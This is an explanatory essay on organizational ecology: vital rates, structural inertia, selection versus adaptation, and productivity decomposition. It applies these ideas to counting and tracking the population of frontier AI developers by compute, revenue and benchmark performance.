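# Organizational ecology and the population of frontier AI developers

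## What is organizational ecology?

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that studies how populations of organizations, such as breweries, labour unions, newspapers or banks, emerge, grow, and later shrink or disappear. Researchers borrow models from population biology and human demography, and most of their evidence is long historical lists of when organizations began and ended. The field took its present shape in 1977, when the American sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman published *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, in which they asked why there are so many kinds of organizations.

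Most research of the time started from a single organization and its managers. In this view, which Hannan and Freeman called the adaptation perspective, managers look for opportunities and threats, decide how to respond and adjust the organization accordingly. Variety among organizations then comes from many such adjustments. Hannan questioned this, asking why so many organizations fail if they are so easy to change (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2002). He and Freeman proposed to study whole populations instead, and to ask which organizations appear in them and which drop out. They thought scholars had neglected this source of variety and doubted that adjustment was the main one, though they did not deny that leaders make strategies or that organizations adjust.

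### Forms, populations and niches

An organizational form is the set of features by which insiders and outsiders recognise a kind of organization, such as a commercial bank or a brewpub. Hannan and Freeman first defined it as a blueprint, meaning the rules and procedures an organization uses to turn inputs into outputs. A researcher could infer the blueprint from the organization chart, from who actually does what, or from what people regard as the proper way to organize. *Ecologists and Institutionalists* (Haveman and David, 2008) describes how some later ecologists lean towards what people regard as proper, and treat a form as an identity that outsiders expect an organization to live up to.

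An organizational population is all the organizations of one form that depend on the same resources in the same period and place. Deciding which organizations belong takes judgement. Carroll (1996), in *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, describes a dispute over the 200 American breweries that he and Anand Swaminathan had counted in late 1989: 25 mass producers, 71 microbreweries and 104 brewpubs, which sell their beer where they brew it. The economist Victor Tremblay objected to putting the small ones in the same study as Budweiser. He argued that they fail the usual antitrust test, because a 5% rise in Budweiser's price would hardly send its drinkers to stouts and ales that cost twice as much. Carroll replied that all three types used the same ingredients and roughly the same techniques to make a drink that people buy for the same purposes, so they could become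 competitors even if they hardly competed in 1989. Both have a point, because the right boundary depends on the question. An economist studying what limits Budweiser's price today can leave out the brewpubs, but someone studying what the industry will turn into needs to include them from the start, or their early history will be missing from the data by the time they matter.

A population's niche consists of all the combinations of resources (customers, capital, skilled staff) that allow it to maintain itself, with new members replacing those that go. Niches differ in width. A generalist serves a broad range of customers and often keeps spare capacity for bad times, while a specialist serves a narrow range and does very well as long as conditions suit it.

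Hannan and Freeman, using a model by the biologist Richard Levins, showed that whether an uncertain market favours specialists or generalists depends on how long each state of the market lasts. Suppose a market spends half its time in each of two very different states, and a specialist scores 10 in one state and 1 in the other, while a generalist scores 4 in both. If the states alternate quickly, an organization's average score is what matters, and the specialist's 5.5 beats the generalist's 4. If each state lasts for years, one long bad spell can kill an organization, so the model multiplies the scores instead of adding them. The specialist then scores the square root of 10 times 1, about 3.2, and the generalist wins. Singh and Lumsden (1990) reviewed the field in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* and found that the available data fit these predictions, but thought that too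 few people had tested them.

Density is the number of organizations in a population, and carrying capacity is the number that the available resources can support. Hannan and Freeman tied the two together with the logistic equation of population biology:

dX/dt = rX(K − X)/K

Here X is density, K is carrying capacity, and r is the rate at which the population grows when it is far below capacity. With K at 100 and r at 0.2, a population of 20 gains about three organizations a year, a population of 50 gains five, and a population of 90 gains fewer than two. (Later ecologists made this more complicated, because early growth in numbers also helps people to take a new form for granted.)

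A second population that draws on the same resources leaves less room for the first. The model accounts for this by subtracting αY from K − X, where Y is the number of rivals and α is the room one rival takes up, measured in members of the first population. If α equals 1 in both directions, the two populations need exactly the same resources, and the model has no stable balance between them, so a shock eventually leads one to replace the other. More generally, the number of forms that can coexist cannot exceed the number of distinct resources plus the number of other constraints on growth. Hannan and Freeman conceded that no real population follows these equations exactly. The limit on coexisting forms is still useful for thinking about regulation, because laws add and remove constraints.

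### Founding rates and mortality rates

Ecologists summarise change in a population by its vital rates, the founding rate and the mortality rate. The mortality rate is a hazard rate: the risk, for an organization that still exists, of ending in the next short interval of time. If T is the age at which an organization ends, the hazard at age t is

h(t) = lim(Δt→0) P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt

Researchers calculate the rate by dividing the number of endings by the total time the organizations spent at risk. Ten closures in 200 firm-years give a rate of 5% a year, whether those firm-years come from 40 firms over five years or 200 firms over one. This assumes a constant risk, and researchers in the field spend much of their time studying how the risk varies with age, size and the number of rivals. The yearly rate also differs from the share of firms that fail over a longer period. At a steady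 5% a year, about 40 in 100 firms will have closed after ten years.

The founding rate needs a different denominator because, as Singh and Lumsden point out, an organization can't be at risk of founding before it exists. Ecologists therefore count foundings per year for the whole population. Dating a founding is also awkward, because many people rent a workshop and print letterheads but never make anything. Most researchers exclude such attempts and date the founding from when the organization begins to take in inputs and supply a product, or from its legal incorporation.

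Mortality is the end of an organization as a separate body, and death rates depend heavily on whether absorption by another organization counts as well as closure. Hannan and Freeman compared *Fortune* magazine's lists of the 500 largest US industrial firms for 1955 and 1975. Of the 1955 firms, 268 were still on the list, 109 still existed but had dropped off it, 122 had disappeared through mergers, and one, which dealt in Cuban sugar, had been liquidated. The death rate over those twenty years was therefore one in 500 if only closures count, and about a quarter if mergers count too. Carroll (1984), in *Organizational Ecology*, added radical transformation as a third kind of mortality. This seems doubtful, because radical transformation is also the extreme case of adaptation.

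### Recording every organization

In the field's standard research design, a researcher picks one population and records every organization that enters or leaves it, however small or short-lived, from the population's origin to the end of the study period. Carroll and Hannan found 2,149 producers in the American car industry between 1885 and 1981, and over 3,000 other organized attempts to build cars that came to nothing. An older count of car companies, covering 1903 to 1924, came to 180.

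Critics said that most of these firms were too small to matter. Carroll replied that nobody can write a rule for excluding the unimportant ones without already knowing which firms succeeded. A rule that admits only firms making at least ten cars a year would drop Buick, Olds and Packard, all of which had tiny early operations. The Williamson Motor Car Company of 1907 never produced a car, but it had $100,000 in capital, which Carroll put at over $1.6 million in 1996 money, and no sensible observer at the time could have dismissed it as a competitor.

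Leaving out small or early firms also distorts the rates. Imagine 100 firms that all open in the same year. Sixty never grow beyond a workshop and close at the end of their third year. The other forty run for ten years, when four of them close and the record ends. The full record has 64 closures in 580 firm-years, or about 11% a year. A trade directory that lists only larger firms contains just the forty, with 4 closures in 400 firm-years, or 1% a year. The directory would also mislead anyone studying why firms survive. If nearly all 100 had borrowed heavily at the start, someone who looked only at the forty might conclude that heavy borrowing leads to success.

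A population's first years deserve particular care because a few events among a handful of small firms may determine an industry's structure for decades. The weakness of studying a single population is that the results describe only that population, and car makers may not behave like labour unions. Ecologists therefore study many populations and look for recurring patterns, such as slow growth in the number of organizations, followed by rapid growth, a levelling off and then decline.

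### Selection and adaptation

*Central perspective and debates in organization theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) lists six debates in the study of organizations, including whether internal adaptation or environmental selection explains changes in organizational forms. Adaptation is change in a population's make-up because existing firms alter what they do. Selection is change because some firms enter, grow, shrink or leave. Suppose that firms with a safety department account for 30% of an industry's output in one decade and 60% in the next. The change is adaptation if firms without a safety department set one up. It is selection if firms that already had one outgrew the rest, or if new firms opened with one, and neither of these requires any firm to close. Carroll (1984) complained that ecologists' own writing had encouraged people to equate selection with the death of organizations,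 when it depends on the balance of births and deaths among kinds of organization.

In its classical form, the theory holds that populations of organizations change mainly through selection, as different organizations replace the old ones. Sunk investments, internal politics and habit keep each organization close to its original form, a tendency ecologists call structural inertia. Hannan and Freeman remarked that failing churches do not turn into shops. They later limited the claim to an organization's core features and allowed that its peripheral features could change.

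They note in a footnote that whether a change counts as selection or adaptation depends on the level of analysis. If careless firms close and careful ones replace them, the industry has adapted even though no individual firm has. Describing this as adaptation by the industry may be more useful to a government that cares about the industry's conduct and not about the fate of particular companies.

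### Who does the selecting

In a textbook market, customers do the selecting. Firms that sell what people want at a price above cost grow, and the others shrink. Laws, regulators, licences and public guarantees can also decide who enters and who survives, which is called institutional selection. A bank may close because its depositors have left or because a regulator has withdrawn its charter, the government's permission to operate. Market and institutional selection often act together, and it can be hard to tell which one caused a given firm to close.

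Hannan and Freeman already noted that licensing keeps firms out of markets and that political decisions sometimes stop firms from leaving. They thought uniform regulation would most often eliminate the smallest organizations, though some rules might hurt middle-sized ones most. Because the number of constraints limits how many organizational forms can coexist, they predicted that replacing many different local rules with one national rule would reduce the number of forms. Adding a national rule to the local ones could instead leave a locality with more forms than before. They also discussed the US government's rescue of the aircraft maker Lockheed in the early 1970s. On their account, large organizations can build ties to other powerful bodies that shield them from selection, but selection then acts on whole networks, which survive or fail together.

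The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that such protection made the whole approach irrelevant to the organizations that matter. "We simply do not let schools and garbage collectors go out of business," he wrote, and he held that large organizations rarely die. Carroll replied that 412 of the 516 colleges founded in 16 American states up to 1927 had died, and that the number of US school districts fell from 127,108 in 1930 to 15,174 in 1974. These figures refute Perrow's claim about schools, but the districts were absorbed into others by public decision, so market competition played little part in their selection. Perrow's claim holds up better for large firms, at least if death means closure, as the single liquidation among the 500 firms of 1955 suggests.

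According to Haveman and David, ecologists study the numbers of organizations and their vital rates, while another school of sociologists, the institutionalists, mainly studies values, expectations and the regulations that embody them. Ecologists want a simple model that holds for unions and breweries alike, while institutionalists want an explanation that fits a particular time and place. Institutionalists also tend to ask why organizations are so similar rather than why they are so varied, though Haveman and David sensibly regard these as two ends of one question. The schools use the word "legitimacy" differently too. For ecologists, a form is legitimate once people take it for granted as the natural way to do something, as they do with universities and basic research. Institutionalists also count legal and political approval, or sociopolitical legitimacy, which a form can have while still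 seeming strange to most people.

Haveman and David think some of the disagreement can be tested by checking whether an ecological pattern holds over a population's whole history or only under certain laws and social customs. Some cases clearly need both schools to explain them. Several forms of American savings-and-loan association died out partly because how people worked and moved around changed, and partly because the Progressive movement had changed public opinion of bureaucracy.

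If rules and public opinion can change which savings associations exist, they might also change which companies build the most powerful AI. A frontier AI developer is an organization that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability then available. Governments can use licences, guarantees, procurement and liability to affect which developers enter, grow and leave. These measures could produce a safer set of developers only if they favoured firms that are safer, rather than firms that are just large or good at paperwork. It is also unclear how well evidence from other industries applies, because ecologists' best evidence comes from populations of hundreds or thousands, and there are few frontier developers. Hannan and Freeman warned in 1977 that their models, which rest on chance processes, lose value as the number of organizations falls.

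## Who are the frontier AI developers?

Between two and about a dozen organizations qualify as frontier AI developers, depending on how one reads "at or near the highest level of capability". Lawmakers and analysts use three main criteria: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, and how close its best model scores to the leading model on an independent test.

### Counting by training compute

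The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of a training run, to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The nonprofit Epoch AI searched for every publicly disclosed model at or above that threshold and had found 33 as of June 2025 (*Data on AI Models*). Going by the model names, they came from twelve developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection in the US, ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei in China, Mistral in France, and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

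Several of these only just qualify. Epoch put the Aramco and Huawei models at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Inflection's at 1.0 × 10^25, and it could not confidently rule out that another 22 models also qualify. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Compute is also a poor guide to firms that build capable models with relatively little of it. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had a model among the 33, and Epoch's figures for two of their earlier models are 1.0 × 10^24 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

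California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. On Epoch's estimates, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3 had crossed it by June 2025, reducing the count from twelve developers to two. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote that no current model met the threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) put the number above 10^26 at a handful, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A count based on a fixed threshold will therefore tend to grow even if the followers get no closer to the leaders.

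### Counting by revenue

California's law puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Brookings estimated that this covered roughly five to eight companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315* named xAI but not Microsoft for the similar Illinois rule.

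Because the revenue test counts developers "together with their affiliates", Google passes it on advertising revenue and Alibaba would pass on revenue from its shops, while an independent developer has to earn the money from AI. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, three independent Chinese developers, had revenues of the order of a billion dollars in mid-2026, according to the fund manager Evli (2026). That is close enough to the $500 million threshold that the choice of year could decide whether they count.

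Defining frontier developers by AI revenue alone would give a much shorter list. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Leading AI companies* that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The business publication The Information analysed 34 AI start-ups with close to $80 billion in combined annual revenue and found that Anthropic and OpenAI took 89% of it, according to the German technology site The Decoder. That figure leaves out Google and Meta, two of their main rivals, because they are not start-ups.

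### Counting by closeness to the best model

Performance fits the definition of a frontier developer better than compute or revenue, but it gives the least stable count. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57, Google's 50 and Moonshot's 46. If "near" means within five points of the leader, there were two frontier developers; within ten points there were three, and within twelve at least four. Five developers, including Meta, each led at least one of the nine tests.

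The choice of tests mattered as much as the cut-off. The gap between the leader and the best model from an open-weight developer (one that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download and run) was 3 points on the previous version of the index and 12 on the new one. A five-point cut-off would have included Moonshot before the revision and excluded it afterwards, though most of that change came from the new tests rather than from Moonshot.

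New releases also change the count. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that by mid-November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 on the same index, overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google had been eight points behind the leader only weeks earlier.

The ranking is different again on Arena, a platform where people vote between two anonymous answers. In its ranking for 23–29 November, published in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google, Meta and Anthropic filled the overall top ten, and OpenAI was absent. OpenAI had four of the top ten places for front-end web development, where Alibaba came ninth. The best Chinese model overall ranked 22nd but was only 39 points behind the leader, which on the usual Elo scale means voters would prefer the leader in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The rank makes the gap look much larger than it is, partly because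 one developer can hold several places, as Anthropic did with six of the top ten.

### The main developers

The table lists ten developers that matter under at least one of these rules. The founding year is the company's, and Google, Meta and Alibaba were founded long before they trained anything like a frontier model. The exact November release dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which took them from the companies' announcements.

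| Developer | Founded | Country | Status | Weights of leading models | Last frontier release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | US | Independent | Closed | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | US | Independent | Closed | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 Nov 2026 |
| Google | 1998 | US | Division (Google DeepMind) | Closed | Gemini 4 Neon, 18 Nov 2026 |
| Meta | 2004 | US | Division | Closed, with a separate open model | Muse Wonder, Oct 2026 |
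| SpaceXAI | 2023, as xAI | US | Division of SpaceX | Closed | Grok 4.7, by Nov 2026 |
| Alibaba | 1999 | China | Division | Closed, with open smaller models | Qwen4-Max, 16 Nov 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | China | Independent | Usually open | Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Oct 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | China | Independent | Open | V4.1 Flash, Oct 2026 version |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 2019 | China | Independent | Open | GLM-5.3, by Oct 2026 |
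| Mistral | 2023 | France | Independent | Mixed | Mistral Large 2, 2024 (by compute) |

"Chinese" and "open-weight" are becoming less interchangeable, though commentators often treat them as the same thing. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, and Moonshot had not yet released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis scored it. The best downloadable models in late October, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32 against the leader's 58. Epoch's measure of hacking ability shows a smaller gap, with the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones. There are also more Chinese developers than the table suggests. IT之家 counted seven with a model among the thirty best for front-end development in mid-November, including Baidu, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi.

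Mistral is the hardest developer to classify. It is the only European developer on Epoch's June 2025 list, which includes two of its models. The larger, Mistral Large 2, was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Mistral has released models since, but none was among the leaders that Artificial Analysis named in October 2026 or in Arena's overall top ten in late November. Europe therefore has a frontier developer by the EU's threshold, but probably none by performance.

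### How developers entered

Some developers began as new companies with no parent in the field. DeepMind opened in London in 2010 and OpenAI in San Francisco in 2015. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, and a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023.

Others came from people who left an existing developer. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in 2023. OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its former chief technology officer started Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. The last two are hard to classify. Thinking Machines ranked 21st in Newcomer's *The AI 100*, a November 2026 ranking of private AI companies, and has released models, while Safe Superintelligence still had no public product. An ecologist who wanted to record every organized attempt, as Carroll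 and Hannan did for cars, would include both, but nearly every rule based on models or revenue would exclude Safe Superintelligence.

The best large-scale evidence on staff movement is *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers moving between firms from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most accounted for 73% of these moves in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Yet the firms at the centre of the network changed more often than in other kinds of work. In the US, about 73% of the central firms kept their position from one year to the next, compared with about 91% for non-AI staff. These findings are only suggestive for frontier developers, because the study covers all industries, with Walmart and General Motors among the ten most central US firms,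 and its data end just before the wave of start-ups in 2023.

Large companies have also entered from other businesses. Google started its Brain research team in 2011 and bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook, now Meta, opened an AI laboratory in 2013. The entry of such firms is hard to date. Epoch lists Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, as trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the industry analyst Patience (2026), in *Edition 15* of his newsletter, called Muse Wonder Meta's first model at the frontier. Meta therefore entered in 2024 by the compute threshold or in October 2026 by Patience's assessment.

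### How developers left

Few sizable developers have closed. Developers have usually exited when a larger company hired their leaders and licensed their technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and paid to license its models. In June Amazon hired the chief executive and several employees of Adept, which was building AI to operate other software, and licensed its technology. In August Google rehired the two former researchers who had founded Character.AI, a chatbot company, and licensed its technology.

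Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all survived as companies, so none of these deals counts as mortality. But Inflection stopped competing to build the largest models and turned to selling AI to businesses, so it left the population without dying, like the firms that dropped off Hannan and Freeman's *Fortune* list but still existed. Epoch's June 2025 count still includes Inflection's two models because it covers models, not active developers. Adept and Character.AI never appeared in that count and are better described as firms that might have reached the frontier than as firms that left it.

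Mergers have removed some developers, as when Google combined Brain and DeepMind in 2023. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025, and SpaceX absorbed the combined company in early 2026. Elon Musk controlled all three companies, so these deals changed xAI's owner and finances more than its leadership. The number of frontier developers stayed the same, because SpaceX had not been one.

No organization appears to have published a complete register of these entries and exits. The closest public source is Epoch's database of AI companies, which covers revenue, funding, staff and compute. However, Epoch applies no formal selection criteria and had not covered Alibaba for lack of data. Its much larger database of models records publication dates, not when developers started or stopped. The Information offers subscribers a Generative AI Database and a Generative AI Takeover List, which may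 fill part of the gap. Without a register, nobody can calculate founding and mortality rates for this population, and even with one, the small number of firms would make the rates hard to estimate. The most likely omissions are small developers that tried to train a large model and quietly stopped.

### Is the frontier narrowing or widening?

In July 2026 the newsletter Big Technology argued that the frontier would include more firms than the two or three that investors in OpenAI and Anthropic had been counting on. *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* noted that Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot had all released competitive models within eight days, with Meta and SpaceX charging far less than Anthropic, and predicted six or more frontier developers. Later that month, *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* described "five, six, or seven" developers at the top. It attributed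 the wider field to open-weight competition from China and to spending by Google, Meta and SpaceX that did not depend on profit.

The case for narrowing rests mostly on money. By Epoch's figures, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which draws on American companies' spending data, also found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue. Firms without that revenue need a rich parent company or very patient investors. In late November, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) suggested in *AI #196* that SpaceX "should probably give up and serve the compute", meaning rent its data centres to others.

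Events since July fit neither forecast neatly. October's index put Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of everyone else. By late November, Google had caught up, Meta had a model near the top of Arena's ranking, and Alibaba was in the top ten for web development. Ramp also reported that the average price of AI models had fallen 21% in a month, and it expected new entrants to push prices down faster, as Big Technology had predicted.

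The wider view looks closer to the truth on present capability, since four or five developers are near the top on most measures. Whether that lasts depends on how long Google, Meta and SpaceX are willing to pay for models that may not cover their costs. Patience observed that Meta makes no money directly from Muse Wonder or the open model it released three days later. The frontier would narrow if a parent company such as Meta or SpaceX changed its plans and stopped paying, possibly while customers still liked the model.

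## Do industries improve because firms change or because they are replaced?

Industries improve in both ways, and the balance differs a lot from one industry to another. Ecologists lean towards replacement because of structural inertia. *Structural inertia and organizational change* (Hannan and Freeman, 1984) derives this inertia from an argument about selection, and researchers have since tested whether it is that strong. Economists, working mostly separately from ecologists, have measured how much of an industry's improvement comes from each source.

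### Why reliable organizations are slow to change

Hannan and Freeman began with two things that formal organizations do better than loose groups of people. Organizations can consistently deliver a product on time and at the promised quality, and they can account for how they spent their resources and which rules led to a decision. Customers often value reliability more than efficiency. Kelly and Amburgey (1991), in *Organizational Inertia and Momentum*, give the example of Eastern Airlines, which promised every shuttle passenger a seat. In June 1961 it put on an extra aircraft for one passenger, and the publicity more than made up for the loss. Accountability matters most when the service is risky. A hospital can't guarantee that a patient will recover, but it can show that a licensed doctor followed accepted procedures.

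To perform reliably, an organization has to reproduce its structure of roles and routines even as staff come and go. It does this by standardising its work and by making its goals and procedures something that members take for granted. Both make the organization harder to change. Staff build their skills and careers around the existing routines and defend them. If customers, investors and members prefer reliable organizations, the survivors will tend to be those that find it hard to change. In this argument, inertia is a by-product of selection for reliable performance.

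Hannan and Freeman defined an organization as having high inertia if it reorganizes its core much more slowly than conditions around it change. A manufacturer that needs three years to replace its main technology is flexible in an industry where technologies last twenty years, but inert in one where they last a year. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to grow with age and size. They also expected a change in core features to raise an organization's risk of death, because it becomes less reliable while it learns new routines. They expected the risk to rise more in complex organizations, which take longer to reorganize.

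Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, later derived a stronger version of the argument, a formal theorem that median inertia rises over time in a closed population. Selection favours inertia more strongly when an organization's design is intricate and when its members can't see clearly how the parts connect. The theorem is deduced from assumptions rather than data, and it applies to closed populations, whereas most industries keep receiving new firms, which may be more flexible than the survivors.

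Haveman and David list eight constraints that Hannan and Freeman thought keep organizations from changing. The four internal ones are investments in plant, equipment and specialised staff; limits on the information that reaches decision-makers; vested interests; and a history that people use to justify past choices and rule out alternatives. The four external ones are legal and economic barriers to entering or leaving a market, limits on what managers can find out about the outside world, the risk of losing legitimacy, and the problem of collective rationality. This last problem is that managers can't judge a change without guessing how everyone else will respond. For example, a shop that opens on Sundays while its rivals are shut may do well, but if every shop opens, they may just spread the same sales over more hours.

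The 1984 argument applies mainly to four core features: an organization's stated goals, forms of authority, core technology (including its members' skills), and marketing strategy, which broadly means the customers it serves and how it attracts resources. Hannan and Freeman thought changes to these were rare and dangerous. They expected organizations to change peripheral features more often and at less risk. Peripheral features protect the core or extend the organization's connections, and include joint ventures, directors who sit on several companies' boards, and mergers with similar firms.

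In a 1995 review, William Barnett and Glenn Carroll distinguished the effects of the process of change from the effects of its content. The process is harmful whatever its purpose, because reorganizing takes time and attention away from normal work. The content may help or hurt, depending on whether the organization fits its surroundings better afterwards. Suppose a firm has a 5% risk of closing each year. Reorganizing raises the risk to 10% for two years, after which a better strategy lowers it to 3%. After five years the firm has a 74% chance of still being open, compared with 77% if it had not reorganized. After ten years the figures are 63% and 60%. Researchers would therefore conclude that change harms such firms if they followed them for five years, but that it helps if they followed them for ten.

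### What happened to organizations that changed

Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory on 136 of the 178 airlines that had held a US certificate by 1985. A federal board controlled entry, exit and fares until October 1978, when deregulation suddenly changed the conditions airlines faced. They followed each airline from 1962, or from its founding if later, to 1985 and recorded four changes in strategy: moving from carrying one product (passengers, mail, parcels or heavy freight) to carrying several, moving back to one, diversifying by buying other businesses, and selling those businesses off.

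Kelly and Amburgey found that airlines became less likely to diversify or sell off businesses after deregulation. They found no clear change in how often airlines altered their mix of products, once they allowed for each airline's history. They took these results as evidence against Hannan and Freeman's theory, because they had derived from it the prediction that a big shock would make core change more likely. That seems backwards, since highly inert airlines would be slow to respond to a shock, and the results could just as well support the theory. Kelly and Amburgey also suggested that new opportunities in flying drew money away from other businesses. They acknowledged that they had not measured several large changes airlines did make, including the switch from linear routes to hub-and-spoke networks.

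Their other main finding, which they called momentum, was that an airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again and, in general, less likely to make the other kinds. Older airlines were also less likely than young ones to make two of the four changes, as inertia theory implies. An airline could therefore change repeatedly and still be constrained by its past, because it tended to repeat the same kind of change.

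None of the four changes had a statistically significant effect on an airline's risk of failure. Kelly and Amburgey counted an airline as failed if it closed or was absorbed by another, but the result was the same when they left out the acquired airlines. However, the study recorded only 89 strategic changes and 62 failures, and the margins of error were wide enough to hide a substantial effect in either direction. Kelly and Amburgey also had to leave out 42 airlines because there was too little data on their size. If these were mostly small or short-lived firms, as seems likely, the study missed some of the airlines most at risk.

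Two studies of whether change makes organizations more likely to fail had mixed results. Kelly and Amburgey report that Heather Haveman, in a 1990 manuscript on California savings and loan associations, found that three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five made no difference. In an earlier study of voluntary organizations, Singh, House and Tucker found that those that changed their service area or sponsor were more likely to fail, those that changed their goals or structure were not, and those that replaced their chief executive were less likely to fail.

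Haveman found in 1992 that diversifying could help organizations after a large shift in outside conditions. Haveman, Russo and Meyer explain this in *Organizational Environments in Flux* by arguing that a sudden industry-wide change makes old routines stop working, so whatever an organization changes to is more likely to be an improvement. In Barnett and Carroll's terms, the process of change still does harm, but the content of the change becomes more valuable because staying the same has become so bad.

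A 2006 study by Hannan, Baron, Hsu and Koçak looked at young technology firms in California. According to Haveman and David, firms that changed their basic model for managing staff grew more slowly in market value and failed more often. Firms that hired a chief executive from outside also grew more slowly in market value, but were no more likely to fail. Haveman and David take this to mean that change is most dangerous when it alters the firm's identity in the eyes of outsiders, in this case investors. This is plausible, but such a change could also upset the staff, and slower growth in market value does not show which effect mattered more.

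These comparisons are hard to interpret because firms in trouble are more likely both to reorganize and to close, so change can appear to cause failure when poor performance causes both. Henrich Greve allowed for this in a 1999 study and still found that change made performance worse on average. Firms that were doing well usually suffered, but poor performers sometimes benefited.

Barnett and Carroll described the evidence in 1995 as fragmentary and occasionally contradictory. In 2008, Haveman and David thought it generally showed that change is harmful, but they also noted studies in which support from members or ties to the state reduced the harm. The evidence supports a modest version of inertia theory, in which core change is risky on average and more so for firms that are doing well. This does not show that industries improve mainly by replacement, because many firms may attempt change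 and survive, and their improvements could outweigh the contribution of entry and exit.

### Splitting an industry's improvement into parts

Economists deal with this by splitting the change in an industry's average into parts. The version by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, starts with an average P in which each firm's score p counts in proportion to its market share s. Writing 0 for the first date and 1 for the second, the change in the average is

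ΔP = Σ s₀(p₁ − p₀) + Σ (p₀ − P₀)(s₁ − s₀) + Σ (p₁ − p₀)(s₁ − s₀) + Σ s₁(p₁ − P₀) − Σ s₀(p₀ − P₀)

The first three sums cover firms that exist at both dates. The within-firm term, s₀(p₁ − p₀), measures how much firms improved, weighted by their original market shares. The between-firm term, (p₀ − P₀)(s₁ − s₀), is positive if firms that started above average gained share. The cross term, (p₁ − p₀)(s₁ − s₀), is positive if the firms that improved also grew. The fourth sum covers entrants, which raise the average if they score above the old average. The last covers firms that left, whose exit raises the average if they scored below the old average.

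Here is an invented example with a safety score between 0 and 1.

| Firm | Share before | Score before | Share after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The average rises from 0.46 to 0.57, a gain of 0.11. Firm A's improvement contributes 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.050. D's entry contributes 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.008, because its score is 0.04 above the old average. C's exit contributes 0.2 × 0.26, or 0.052, because its score was 0.26 below the old average. The between-firm and cross terms are zero because neither A nor B changed its share. Improvement within firms therefore accounts for 45% of the gain, and replacement for 55%.

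The split between C's exit and D's entry depends on which average they are compared with, so we can't conclude that C's exit mattered more than six times as much as D's entry. Some economists use the midpoint of the old and new averages, 0.515, which gives a contribution of −0.003 for D's entry and 0.063 for C's exit. The total is still 0.060, so the combined figure is more trustworthy here.

If instead D never opens and A takes over C's customers, A has 70% of the market and the average rises to 0.61. The within-firm term is still 0.050 and the exit term 0.052, but the change now also includes a between-firm term of 0.028, because A was already better than average, and a cross term of 0.020, because A improved while it grew. This assumes that A keeps its score while absorbing C's business. Barnett and Carroll's point that change can harm a firm is a reason to doubt that it always would.

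### What economists have measured

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan used census records of US factories to study productivity between 1977 and 1987. When they measured output against all inputs, including labour, capital and materials, about half of the growth came from improvement inside factories that stayed open. Roughly a quarter came from factories opening and closing, and most of the rest came from factories that grew as they improved. When they measured output per hour worked instead, about three quarters of the growth came from inside factories that stayed open. New machines raise a factory's output per hour even if it uses its inputs no more efficiently overall.

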